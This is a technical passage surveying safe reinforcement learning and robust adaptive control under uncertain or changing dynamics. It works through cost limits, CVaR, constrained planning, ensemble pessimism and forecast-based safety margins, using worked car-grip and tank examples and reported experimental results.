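A limit on an average can also permit danger that the agent could foresee. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that an unlikely observation may lead to an extremely unsafe belief even when the average over all observations meets the limit. For example, suppose a warning light comes on in 2% of trips and always means ice. A plan that ignored the light and slid once on each of those trips would add only 0.02 to the average number of slides per trip. The limit would permit this plan, even though the agent would know on those trips that it was about to slide.

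#### Limits on the probability of a violation

A limit on the probability of any violation treats ten slides in a trip the same as one, unlike a limit on the expected count. In the two-grip example, each plan above causes at most one slide, so the two limits agree. They would differ for a car that drove fast in all ten rounds. It would slide ten times on poor grip, so the expected number of slides per trip would be 1, but the probability of any slide would still be 0.1.

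Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, compute the probability that an agent never enters an unsafe state, given its state and belief. They define an indicator $g$, which is 1 if the present state is safe and 0 otherwise, and show that the highest achievable probability satisfies

$$V_h(x,b)=\max_u\ g(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,V_h(x',b')\,\big].$$

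The equation has the same form as the one for reward, but it multiplies instead of adding, because one unsafe state makes the whole run unsafe. The same physical state can be safe under one belief and unsafe under another. In the two-grip example, the probability of avoiding every slide is 1 after a slow first round, 0.98 after a probe and 0.9 after a fast round, if the car then drives as safely as possible. A filter that blocked every action with a value below 0.95 would allow the probe and block fast driving, so the car would always probe first and earn 17.1. If its belief in good grip had been 0.96, the filter would have let it drive fast in the first round.

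This probability also averages over the belief, so the probe passes the filter's 5% risk limit even though it causes a slide 20% of the time on poor grip.

For long runs, Li and colleagues replace the probability of never having a violation with the probability of having none before a random stopping time. They say they do this because the original equation does not guarantee that repeated updates settle on one solution. The new measure is also more useful for comparing policies. A policy with a 0.1% risk of violation at every step will almost surely have one eventually, so the original measure gives it zero, the same as a policy that fails at once. If the run stops with probability 1% after each step, the new measure gives the first policy about 0.91. However, the new measure gives little weight to violations hundreds of steps ahead.

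#### Limits on the worst cases

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total reward rather than constrain expected cost, because they argue that it is unclear how to set the costs to obtain the desired risk aversion. At a level $\alpha$ of 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. It covers outcomes that are bad because the context is bad and those that are bad because the agent is unlucky in a normal context.

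The CVaR provably equals the lowest expected reward an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply the probability of any complete course of events by at most $1/\alpha$. The adversary can make bad contexts more likely, bad luck within a context more likely, or both. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it can raise the probability of poor grip from 0.1 to 0.5. Driving fast first then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 9 = 14.5, more than the other plans. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can make poor grip certain, and driving slowly is best, with a reward of 10.

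This objective does not favor the probe at any level, because driving fast first earns at least as much in both contexts and the slide itself does not reduce the reward. A designer who wants to limit slides has to subtract them from the reward or apply a tail measure to the violations.

Rigter and colleagues tested their method in a betting game with six rounds. The agent starts with 10 units of money and does not know its probability of winning. Its prior puts that probability at 0.91 on average, but is so vague that one lost bet reduces the estimate to 0.45. A small first bet would therefore be a very informative probe. But at $\alpha = 0.03$ the method finished with almost exactly 10 in every evaluation, so it must hardly have bet. A planner that maximised the average finished with 59.36 on average, but lost everything in the worst 3% of games. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the risk-averse method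 averaged 46.84 and raised the result in the worst fifth of games from 17.07 to 20.09.

At the strict level, a method that replaced the unknown probability with its average lost everything in the worst 3% of games. If the chance of winning were fixed at 0.91, the probability of losing twice in a row at the start would be 0.8%. Under the actual prior it is 5%, because the first loss makes a bad context more likely. Planning with the average dynamics therefore underestimates the risk that one bad context will cause a series of failures.

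In the second test, a car chose a route over four types of road whose travel times it had to learn. It scored 80 points for arriving, minus the travel time. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the risk-averse method raised the average score of the worst fifth of trips from 21.46 to 27.76 but lowered the overall average from 50.16 to 38.33. Losing about 12 points on average to gain about 6 on the worst fifth of trips is worthwhile only for an operator who cares much more about the bad trips.

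The two-grip example shows how much the choice of limit matters:

| Limit | Best plan | Average reward | Expected slides on poor grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast first | 18.9 | 1 |
| 0.05 on average over the belief | Probe first (62.5%) or fast first (37.5%) | 17.8 | 0.5 |
| After every action, a 95% chance of avoiding all slides | Probe first | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 in every context | Slow throughout (75%) or probe first (25%) | 11.8 | 0.05 |
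| No slide in any context | Slow throughout | 10 | 0 |

A car under the strictest limit never learns that the road is good, because every informative action might cause a slide if the road were poor.

### Solving the problem with linear programming

Three plans are easy to compare by hand, but the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as Duff notes. With two inputs and two observations possible at each step, ten steps produce more than a million histories.

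One method treats the whole problem as a linear programme, an optimisation in which the objective and the limits are weighted sums. In the example, let $s$, $p$ and $f$ be the probabilities of starting slowly, with a probe and fast. The programme is

$$\max\ 10s+17.1p+18.9f\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.02p+0.1f\le 0.05,\quad s+p+f=1,$$

with no probability below zero. In a larger problem the variables are $y(x,b,u)$, the expected number of times that the agent will apply input $u$ in state $x$ with belief $b$, with later steps counting for less. Further equations ensure that the agent enters each state and belief as often as it leaves. A limit in every context fits the same form. The belief $b(\theta)$ is the share of the visits to $(x,b)$ that occur in context $\theta$, so each context adds one constraint:

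$$\sum_{x,b,u} y(x,b,u)\,\frac{b(\theta)}{b_0(\theta)}\,c_\theta(x,u)\le d ,$$

where $b_0$ is the prior.

Planning is difficult because there are infinitely many beliefs. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, keep only a finite sample. When an observation leads to a belief outside the sample, their method replaces that belief with a nearby sampled one, chosen at random with closer beliefs more likely. A belief consists of counts of outcomes. If an agent starts with a count of one success and one slip and then observes eight successes and two slips, the counts become nine and three, and the estimated probability of a slip is 0.25.

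Lee, Jang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the reward. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the greatest distance between a belief the agent can reach and the nearest sampled one, and it is larger when the cost limit leaves little slack. In practice the bound is very loose. In one of their tests, a chain of five states with a cost limit of 25, it is about 495,000 times $\varepsilon$. No policy can earn more than 1,000 in that test, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.002.

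Their experiments are better evidence. They compared the method with CBEETLE, an earlier algorithm from Kim, Kim and Poupart's *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012). In one test, an agent had to reach a goal near a cliff without knowing how often its moves would slip, and it incurred a cost for being close to the edge. With a cost limit of 30, the new method computed for 1.5 minutes and earned a reward of 150.19 at a cost of 25.99. CBEETLE took more than three hours, earned −104.52 and exceeded the limit with a cost of 54.64. Tightening the limit from 100 to 30 reduced the new method's reward by only about a tenth, because the agent lost little reward by taking a detour away from the edge. On the chain problem with the loosest limit, CBEETLE earned more than the new method, 355.85 against 339.77, and used nearly all of the cost it was allowed.

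Each test also had a harder version, in which the probability of a slip depended on the action, so there were more unknown probabilities. In all seven comparisons on the chain and the cliff, the new method earned 1.5% to 5% less in the harder version. Lee, Jang and colleagues attribute the loss to the more conservative behaviour that greater uncertainty requires.

The test with continuous states went less well. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and incurred a cost for moving away from the centre. Under limits of 50, 40 and 30, the algorithm estimated its policies' costs at 49.48, 40.00 and 30.00, but the actual costs were 30.18, 15.99 and 7.03. Overestimating costs kept the policies within their limits but lost reward unnecessarily. The policy for the limit of 50 nearly met the limit of 30, and it dropped the pole far less often than the policy computed for 30. The approximation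 probably caused the overestimates, since it reduced the continuous states to 256 representatives and used a small sample of beliefs.

### Solving the problem with tree search

A second approach is to plan only for the current situation, treating the context as a hidden part of the state. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only signals of the true state. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extends a standard search method to problems with cost limits.

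The planner draws a hidden state from its current belief, simulates a possible future and repeats this thousands of times. The simulations form a tree that branches with every action and observation. For each action the planner records the average total reward $Q_R$ and the average total cost $Q_C$, and it ranks actions by $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The planner raises $\lambda$ if the top-ranked action would exceed the cost limit and lowers it if that action would leave part of the limit unused.

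In the two-grip example, with a penalty of 10 per slide, driving fast first is worth 17.9 and the probe 16.9. The planner therefore chooses to drive fast, which breaks the limit of 0.05, so it raises the penalty. At a penalty of 30, the probe is worth more, 16.5 against 15.9, but it causes fewer slides than the limit allows, so the planner lowers the penalty. At 22.5, both are worth 16.65, and the planner chooses between them at random, with probabilities that meet the limit exactly.

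The search includes a bonus for actions that it has seldom simulated, which directs computing time but does not encourage probing of the real system. The planner probes the real system only if it finds in simulation that the information is worth gathering.

After each real action, the new budget is the cost that the plan assigned to the branch that occurred. This is $d'$ in the constrained Bellman equation, and the tree already contains an estimate of it.

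Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the planner with a simulated Mars rover that has to collect good rocks and leave the map. The rover does not know which rocks are good but can examine them from a distance. Each examination adds 1 to a discounted total that must not exceed 1, as does any action with a negative reward, so gathering information and violations count toward the same limit. On a 5-by-5 map with seven rocks, the planner earned a reward of 11.36 with a total of 0.79, while an offline linear-programming method earned 12.77 with a total of 0.78. With eight rocks on a 7-by-7 map, the offline method returned a policy that exceeded the limit, with a total of 1.20, while the planner earned 9.36 with a total of 0.56. The offline method could not handle the larger maps, the largest of which had over seven million states.

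They also tried a simpler planner that ruled out any action whose estimated cost exceeded the limit. It behaved almost at random on the rover task, because early estimates exceeded the limit for every action. In the two-grip example, with accurate estimates, it would probe every time and earn 17.1 instead of 17.8.

The search sometimes exceeded its limit. In a version of the video game Pong that penalised the player for leaving the centre of the screen, the penalty was 49.95 under a limit of 50 but 25.36 under a limit of 20.

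### Policies trained over many contexts

Both methods compute a plan for one prior and need considerable time, either before the run or at each step. Another approach, meta-reinforcement learning, moves the computation into training. A designer samples thousands of contexts from the prior, simulates each, and trains a neural network to collect as much reward as possible across all of them. The network receives the history of its own run, so it can adapt without being told the context.

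A recurrent network keeps a running summary of past observations and can learn to store in it whatever it needs to know about the context. The summary then serves as the belief. VariBAD, a method from 2020, does this explicitly. Li and colleagues describe it as inferring a compact representation of the task from experience and giving it to the policy together with the state. Because training counts the reward of the whole run, the best possible network would probe exactly when the Bayes-adaptive solution does.

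Other methods adjust the network's parameters with a few gradient steps in each new context. Li and colleagues consider this inefficient for complex control tasks, partly because the parameters reflect the agent's uncertainty only indirectly. Without a representation of uncertainty, a policy has little basis for deciding whether a test is worth its risk.

#### Training with a cost limit

*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the lost reward and constraint violations of a gradient-based method. Both bounds tighten as the tasks become more similar. They are averages over tasks, so they can hold even when nearly all the violations occur in a few difficult contexts, such as roads with poor grip.

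*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) sets the stricter condition that the agent must not violate its constraints while it adapts to a new task. Tasks may differ in their dynamics, such as friction or joint damping. The agent starts with a policy from training and moves towards the best policy for the new task in as few real interactions as possible.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks that keep their parameters fixed after training and adapt only through their history. The policy also receives its remaining cost budget as an input, so the user can change the limit without retraining. The limit applies separately to the expected cost of each episode (a complete attempt at the task), so the first episode, in which the agent knows least, gets no larger allowance than the others. A limit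 on the total cost across episodes would let the agent use more of its allowance on early tests, when the information would be useful for longest.

A separate multiplier for each episode made training unstable, and a single shared multiplier tends to penalise episodes that already meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and three episodes cost 14, 9 and 6. A penalty on the total cost would also push down the costs of the second and third episodes. Moeini and colleagues penalise only the excess, here the 4 in the first episode, and raise the multiplier in proportion to the worst excess. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the scheme's solutions are the optimal policies of the original problem. The proof assumes exact optimisation, which training a neural network only approximates.

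In experiments, the agents earned more reward and incurred less safety cost as their history grew, and they acted more boldly when they had a larger cost budget. They also outperformed both methods that adapt by gradient steps and methods that imitate another algorithm's learning history.

#### Whether trained policies probe

Improvement over successive episodes shows that a policy adapts, but not that it probes. Passive learning could produce the same result.

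Training may also fail to discover a useful probe. In the two-grip example, a network that starts by driving slowly earns 10. If it probes before it has learnt to use the result, it continues slowly and earns 9, so training discourages the probe. The network earns 17.1 only when it both probes and adjusts its driving to the result. Planning avoids this problem because the backward calculation finds the best response to each result before it computes the probe's value.

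Training a second policy that is given the context from the start makes it possible to distinguish probing from passive learning. In the two-grip example, the informed car would never spend a round braking for no reward, so an uninformed car that does is braking to gain information. In more complex tasks the comparison is less clear because the two policies also differ in caution, but it is still more informative than reward curves alone.

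### Contexts missing from the prior

All these methods depend on which contexts the prior includes. Bayes' rule multiplies a context's prior probability by the likelihood of the data, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Suppose the road is damp, but the car's model includes only good and poor grip. The probe gives the same result as on good grip, while fast driving causes a slide 30% of the time. The car probes, concludes that the grip is certainly good and drives fast for nine rounds. It slides 2.7 times on average, although its plan was meant to keep the average at or below 0.05. The first slide should reveal the mistake, but the car has ruled out every context except good grip, where its model gives a slide zero probability. The denominator in Bayes' rule is therefore zero, and the car cannot update its beliefs. Requiring the limit to hold in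 every context does not help, because damp grip is not one of the contexts.

A trained network still outputs an action for a history unlike any in its training, but nothing guarantees that the action is safe. Moeini and colleagues tested their agents outside the training range by moving the goals and obstacles to new positions, so these tests are only indirect evidence about dynamics outside that range, such as a grip lower than any in training.

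Adding unlikely contexts to the prior is a precaution that has little downside. If the car's prior had assigned damp grip a probability of just 1%, the first slide after a successful probe would have revealed that the road was damp. A car that drove fast until that slide and slowly afterwards would have slid at most once on the damp road, and 0.96 times on average instead of 2.7.

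## Cautious adaptation with worst-case limits that loosen as data arrive

A controller can avoid most of the computation of belief planning by not calculating the value of information. It keeps a set of contexts consistent with the data, applies only inputs that would be safe in every one of them, and removes contexts that new data from ordinary operation rule out. Its limits are tight at first and loosen as the set shrinks. Like a certainty-equivalent controller, it learns passively, but its plans account for the worst remaining context, not just the most likely one.

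### Robust adaptive model predictive control

Control engineers often implement this idea with model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first one, observes the new state and plans again. In robust adaptive MPC, every plan must satisfy the constraints for every context in the uncertainty set, and the controller updates the set between plans.

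Suppose the level in the tank must stay within 3 of its midpoint, the disturbance never exceeds 0.3 in either direction, and the gain lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The operator wants the level as high as possible. The level starts at the midpoint, 0, and the true gain is 1.

The controller first computes a tube, the region that contains the level at each future step for every gain in the set and every allowed disturbance. After a positive input $u$, the next level lies between $0.5u - 0.3$ and $1.5u + 0.3$. The upper edge must not exceed 3, so the largest allowed input is 1.8. If the gain were known, the controller could apply 2.7.

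For longer plans the controller needs a feedback rule, because disturbances accumulate. With no corrections, the tube would grow by 0.3 on each side at every step and fill the whole tank after ten steps. Suppose the controller corrects each deviation from the planned level with an input of the same size in the opposite direction. A deviation $e$ then becomes $(1-b)e + w$ at the next step, where $w$ is the disturbance. The largest deviation $s$ that can persist satisfies

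$$s = \max_b |1-b|\,s + \bar w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\bar w}{1-\max_b|1-b|},$$

where $\bar w$ is the noise bound. For gains between 0.5 and 1.5 this gives $s = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The planned level must therefore stay 0.6 below the limit, at 2.4 or lower. This reduction is called constraint tightening.

The controller now applies the input of 1.8. If the disturbance happens to be zero in that step, the level rises to 1.8. Set-membership identification, which removes every gain that the data contradict, then leaves only gains between 0.83 and 1.17. The controller recomputes the tube for the smaller set and can plan for a higher level:

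| Possible gains | Margin | Highest planned level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.83 to 1.17 | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| Exactly 1 | 0.30 | 2.70 |

A single input, chosen only to raise the level, recovers 0.24 of the 0.30 that uncertainty about the gain had cost.

Learning then almost stops. Near the planned level the corrections are no larger than 0.36, and a test of that size narrows the gain only to an interval of width 1.67, five times wider than the one the controller already has. The set of possible gains shrinks further only when a disturbance nears its bound. The slow learning hardly matters in this tank, because the remaining uncertainty causes a loss of only 0.06 in level.

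When a system has many state variables, the exact tube soon has too many faces to compute, so designers usually give its cross-section a fixed shape, such as a box, and let the controller adjust only its size and position. This shape includes some states that the system could never reach, which adds caution that more data cannot remove.

### Why shrinking sets preserve safety

A safe plan now does not ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next step, when the controller replans. For example, a car that plans only one second ahead could get too close to an obstacle to stop. Engineers therefore require each plan to end in a region where a known feedback rule keeps the system within its limits in every context in the set. In the tank, this region is the whole allowed range. Even at the upper limit of 3, an input of −0.6 keeps the next level at or below $3 - 0.5\times0.6 + 0.3 = 3$.

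The proof that a safe plan always exists compares two successive steps. Let $\Theta_t$ be the uncertainty set at step $t$, and suppose the controller has a plan that is safe for all of $\Theta_t$. After applying the first input, it can keep the remaining inputs and add one step of the feedback rule at the end. The true context is in $\Theta_t$, so the real state lies inside the tube. The new set $\Theta_{t+1}$ is a subset of $\Theta_t$, so every future possible under the new set was already possible under the old one. The old plan with its extra step is therefore still safe, though the controller may find a better one.

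Like set-membership identification, the argument assumes that the initial set contains the true context, that the noise stays within its bound and that the context does not change. It also requires a safe plan at the start, which may not exist if the initial set is very wide.

A change of context can break the guarantee even if the new context was in the original set. Suppose the tank level is 1.8, the controller has narrowed the gain to between 0.83 and 1.17, and an engineer then fits a stronger pump with a gain of 1.5. The controller still allows inputs up to 0.77, since $1.8 + 1.17\times0.77 + 0.3 = 3$. With the new pump, the level could reach 3.26 and the tank would overflow.

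A designer who knows how fast the context can drift can widen the set at every step. If the gain can change by 0.05 per step, the interval from 0.83 to 1.17 returns to its original width in seven steps without new data. The sets are then no longer nested, so the leftover plan may be unsafe under the wider set. The safety guarantee has to come from a backup policy that is safe for the whole original range and that the controller can always return to.

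### Worst-case costs in learned models

Robust adaptive MPC works best when the form of the dynamics is known and only a few parameters are unknown. For a robot that learns its dynamics with neural networks, researchers often replace the uncertainty set with several models that all fit the data. These can be separately trained networks (an ensemble) or samples from a posterior, which is a probability distribution over models given the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. A pessimistic agent judges a policy by the models that predict the worst results.

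*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the first, its method, CARL, trains an ensemble in simulated environments with different dynamics, where failures do no harm. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole whose length varies between 0.4 and 0.8. The ensemble isn't given the length, so its predictions have to reflect uncertainty about it.

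In the second phase the agent enters a new environment where failures count. At each step it

1. proposes many action sequences and uses the ensemble to simulate a range of outcomes for each;
2. scores each sequence by the average reward of the worst half of its outcomes;
3. applies the first action of the best sequence;
4. adds the result to its data and trains the ensemble further.

As the predictions become more precise, the worst half of the outcomes moves closer to the average, so the agent acts more boldly under the same rule.

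CARL also has a version for environments where the designer can label catastrophic states. It scores each action sequence by its average reward minus a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe, averaged over the ensemble. If one model in five predicts a crash with certainty and the others predict none, the average is 20%, and a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a robust constraint would rule out the sequence.

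Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on a longer pole, a wider car, a simulated running robot with a different disabled joint, and a robotic hand with larger balls. In all four settings it earned more reward with fewer catastrophes than other reinforcement learning methods, including meta-learning. The test poles were up to 2.5 long, three times the longest in training. There is no guarantee that the models' predictions will differ enough to reveal their errors so far outside the training data.

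#### Pessimism about cost and optimism about reward

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, applied the worst case directly to a constrained Markov decision process. Their method, LAMBDA, learns a model of the environment from camera images and samples several versions of it from an approximate posterior. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J^c(\pi,p)\le d,$$

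where $\mathcal P$ is the set of sampled models, $J$ the expected reward and $J^c$ the expected cost. The agent takes the highest cost that any model predicts, but also the highest reward, which may come from a different model. The optimism is deliberate, because pessimism alone can leave an agent exploring too little. It draws the agent towards actions that might pay well, as long as no model predicts too much cost.

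The researchers tested LAMBDA on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without hitting obstacles. After training, LAMBDA was the only method that met the cost limit in all six tasks, though it failed to learn one of them, pushing a box to a goal. It trained for one or two million steps, while the methods without a learned model trained for at least ten million. A version that averaged the models' predictions produced less safe policies that earned less reward. During training, however, LAMBDA incurred about as much cost as the methods it was compared with, so its pessimism made the final policy safe but did not make the learning process safe.

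CERL, which As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, developed from LAMBDA, aims to meet the limit throughout learning. It keeps the worst-case cost but drops the optimism about reward, and it maximises

$$J(\pi) + \eta\log\big(d - J^c_{\text{worst}}(\pi)\big),$$

where $J^c_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest cost that any model in an ensemble predicts and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for coming close to the limit. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches $d$, so the optimiser changes the policy only in small steps near the boundary.

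On three navigation tasks with more obstacles than usual, CERL was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA and a standard method without a learned model each took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. After five million steps, CERL performed slightly worse than LAMBDA on one task and about as well on the other two. The researchers think the optimiser was crucial to this result, but their comparison cannot confirm this because CERL also estimates uncertainty differently. CERL also has no guarantee in practice, since the optimiser's theory requires smooth dynamics, a safe initial policy and unbiased gradient estimates, which are hard to verify.

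#### How many models are enough

Planning for the worst of five models covers the real system only if at least one of the five resembles it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate how many sampled models would ensure this. They represent the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near past data.

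Their algorithm draws $M$ functions before learning starts. After each episode, it computes a confidence band around the new mean prediction and clips every function to fit inside it. The clipping is permanent, so each function stays inside all the bands so far. These bands shrink like the nested sets of robust adaptive MPC. The agent may use a policy only if its predicted cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under every function, where

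$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $\zeta$ bounds the error of the sample closest to the real dynamics, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics that do not change, a known bound on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe for all dynamics within that bound.

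The theorem's requirements are far from practical. With 100 steps, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, $\Delta_\zeta$ equals $200{,}000\,\zeta$, so keeping the tightening below 1 requires a sample within 0.000005 of the real dynamics. If the real dynamics may lie up to three prior standard deviations from the initial model, the formula for $M$ requires at least 200 million samples for 95% confidence, and many more for a match that close. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies.

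In simulated tests with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, their method met the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the mean prediction violated it in both tasks. They also ran a variant with neural networks on a remote-controlled racing car, starting from recorded driving data. The car had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. The variant improved on the initial policy and stayed within its limit, while the version with only a mean estimate had higher costs during training.

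Unlike CERL, this method sometimes explores to gain information. It requires each policy to visit states and inputs whose total predicted uncertainty reaches a given threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the threshold, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best policy known to be safe.

### Limits that follow a changing context

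Limits that only loosen are unsuitable when the context keeps changing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, set the safety margin from recent prediction errors, so it can widen again. Their controller predicts a safety value for the next step, subtracts the margin and accepts only inputs for which the result is not negative. The margin is a quantile of past errors, and the controller adjusts the quantile after every step:

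$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \delta(\alpha^c - e_k).$$

Here $\alpha^c$ is the intended share of errors larger than the margin, $\delta$ is a learning rate, and $e_k$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A smaller $\alpha$ means a wider margin. With an intended share of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, each step without a miss raises $\alpha$ by 0.005, and each miss lowers it by 0.045. The rule does not need a fixed context, but it controls the share of misses only over a long run. Just after a sudden change, the margin is still too narrow because the rule widens it only after a miss.

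Another approach is to infer the context and choose the limits accordingly. CASRL, a 2021 method, infers the current context with a probabilistic model and uses it to simulate possible trajectories, according to Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). CASRL does not forecast the next context, but Tomashevskiy developed three methods that do. He tested them mainly on one simulated task, in which a car merges onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change.

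#### Forecasting the next context

In the first method, FC-Goal, the context is constant within an episode and changes between episodes. At the start of each episode, a neural network infers the context from a short window of driving, and another network forecasts the contexts of at least ten future episodes. The method uses past forecast errors to construct a region that should contain the true context with a chosen probability. It predicts a low quantile of the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that increases with speed. A filter rejects any action sequence whose predicted clearance is too small for at least one context in the region. If it rejects every sequence, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

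Tomashevskiy compared simpler versions in a setting where the context stayed the same from one episode to the next with probability 0.7:

| Safety layer | Collision rate | Final reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Limit from the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without calibrated uncertainty | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
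| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The fixed limit lowered the reward by about 6% and kept the car far from other vehicles. The full method had far fewer collisions and a higher reward than the agent with no limits, although its car came closer to other vehicles. Most of the improvement over the fixed limit came from using the current context. Forecasting without calibration added little, but allowing for forecast errors removed most of the remaining collisions.

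The method also reduced collisions on road layouts that the agents had not trained on, but these results are less certain. The collision rates listed for the motorway layout, 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it, are exactly the averages of the main merging results, so at least one row is probably mislabelled.

The guarantee is weaker than the collision rates suggest. If the context region misses the true context with probability at most $\alpha$ and each clearance prediction fails with probability at most $q$, the car keeps its margin for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha-nq$. With $\alpha = q = 0.05$ and ten steps, this bound is only 0.45. Guaranteeing 95% over the same ten steps with $\alpha = 0.02$ would require $q$ to be at most 0.003. The guarantee also requires both error rates to hold in contexts that differ from the calibration data, where they are hardest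 to verify.

#### Tightening limits when change outpaces adaptation

LILAC+, the method that Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes, also asks whether the agent can adapt quickly enough. It computes the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{forecast speed of context change}}{\text{estimated speed of safe adaptation}}$$

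and estimates the denominator from the largest recent change after which the car returned to safe driving without emergency action. If $\rho$ exceeds 1, the method requires larger gaps and longer times to collision. It also divides the remaining violation budget over the remaining steps, and gives each step a smaller share when the forecast risk or $\rho$ is high. With a budget of 10 for 50 steps, the share is 0.2 per step, and a risk term of 1 together with an excess of 1 in $\rho$ would reduce it to 0.07.

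Under the strongest changes, the results over 30 runs were:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations but also a third of the reward, a loss of 0.36 units of reward per violation avoided. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations and another 8% of the reward, a loss of about 3 units per further violation avoided. Whether LILAC+ is worth the additional loss depends on how serious a violation is.

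The detector in this experiment reads the context directly from the simulator, so the experiment does not test whether LILAC+ can infer a hidden context. The safety argument also depends on accurate forecasts, changes that are not too abrupt, and a safe action or fallback at every step.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a separate test of whether the environment is changing faster than the agent can adapt. An encoder infers the current context from recent driving, and the method forecasts the context ten updates ahead. It then compares the distance between the two with the size of past changes from which the agent recovered quickly. If the forecast change is larger, the method lowers the risk limit and replaces actions that exceed it. It can also reduce the reward for risky actions during training.

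With both measures, the violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change fell from 0.069 to 0.044. Replacing actions alone gave a rate of 0.051, but it beat the combination on the worst burst of violations (0.034 against 0.054) and on the rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change (0.031 against 0.040). The results do not include task reward, so the effect of this caution on reward is unknown.

The test provides little evidence about recovery after a change, because the context had a 50% chance of changing at every step. About 500 more changes would occur within the 1,000 steps meant to show early recovery. Without any safety measure, the violation rate was nearly the same in the early and late windows (0.069 and 0.070), as expected if both measured continual change. The results are evidence that filtering risky actions helps in a rapidly changing environment, but not that the speed comparison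 identifies which changes are too fast.

### Whether pessimism blocks learning

The main objection to these methods is that worst-case assumptions can keep the agent from collecting the data that would let it relax them. This doesn't always happen. In the tank example, the gain affects the result of every input, and the largest safe input was also a strong test of the gain.

Braking on an unknown road gives the opposite result, because gentle stops never reach the limit of grip. A robust controller that allows for snow never brakes harder than snow permits, so its data can't rule out snow, and it keeps the longer stopping distance even on a dry road.

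CARL's scoring rule can cause the same problem. In the two-grip example, fast driving earns 2 per round on good grip and nothing on poor grip. If 30% of roads have poor grip, the worst half of outcomes from driving fast for all ten rounds includes the 30% with a reward of 0 and another 20% with a reward of 20. The average of that half is 8, less than the 10 from driving slowly. The car therefore drives slowly, learns nothing about the grip, and earns half of what it could on the 70% of roads with good grip. If only 10% of roads have poor grip, the score for driving fast is 16, so the car drives fast from the start and slides on the roads with poor grip.

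This planner would never score a plan higher for spending a round on a brake test. It scores fixed sequences of actions, so it cannot plan to drive fast if the test shows good grip and slowly otherwise. Testing and then driving fast earns 18 on good grip and 0 on poor grip, which is never better than driving fast from the start.

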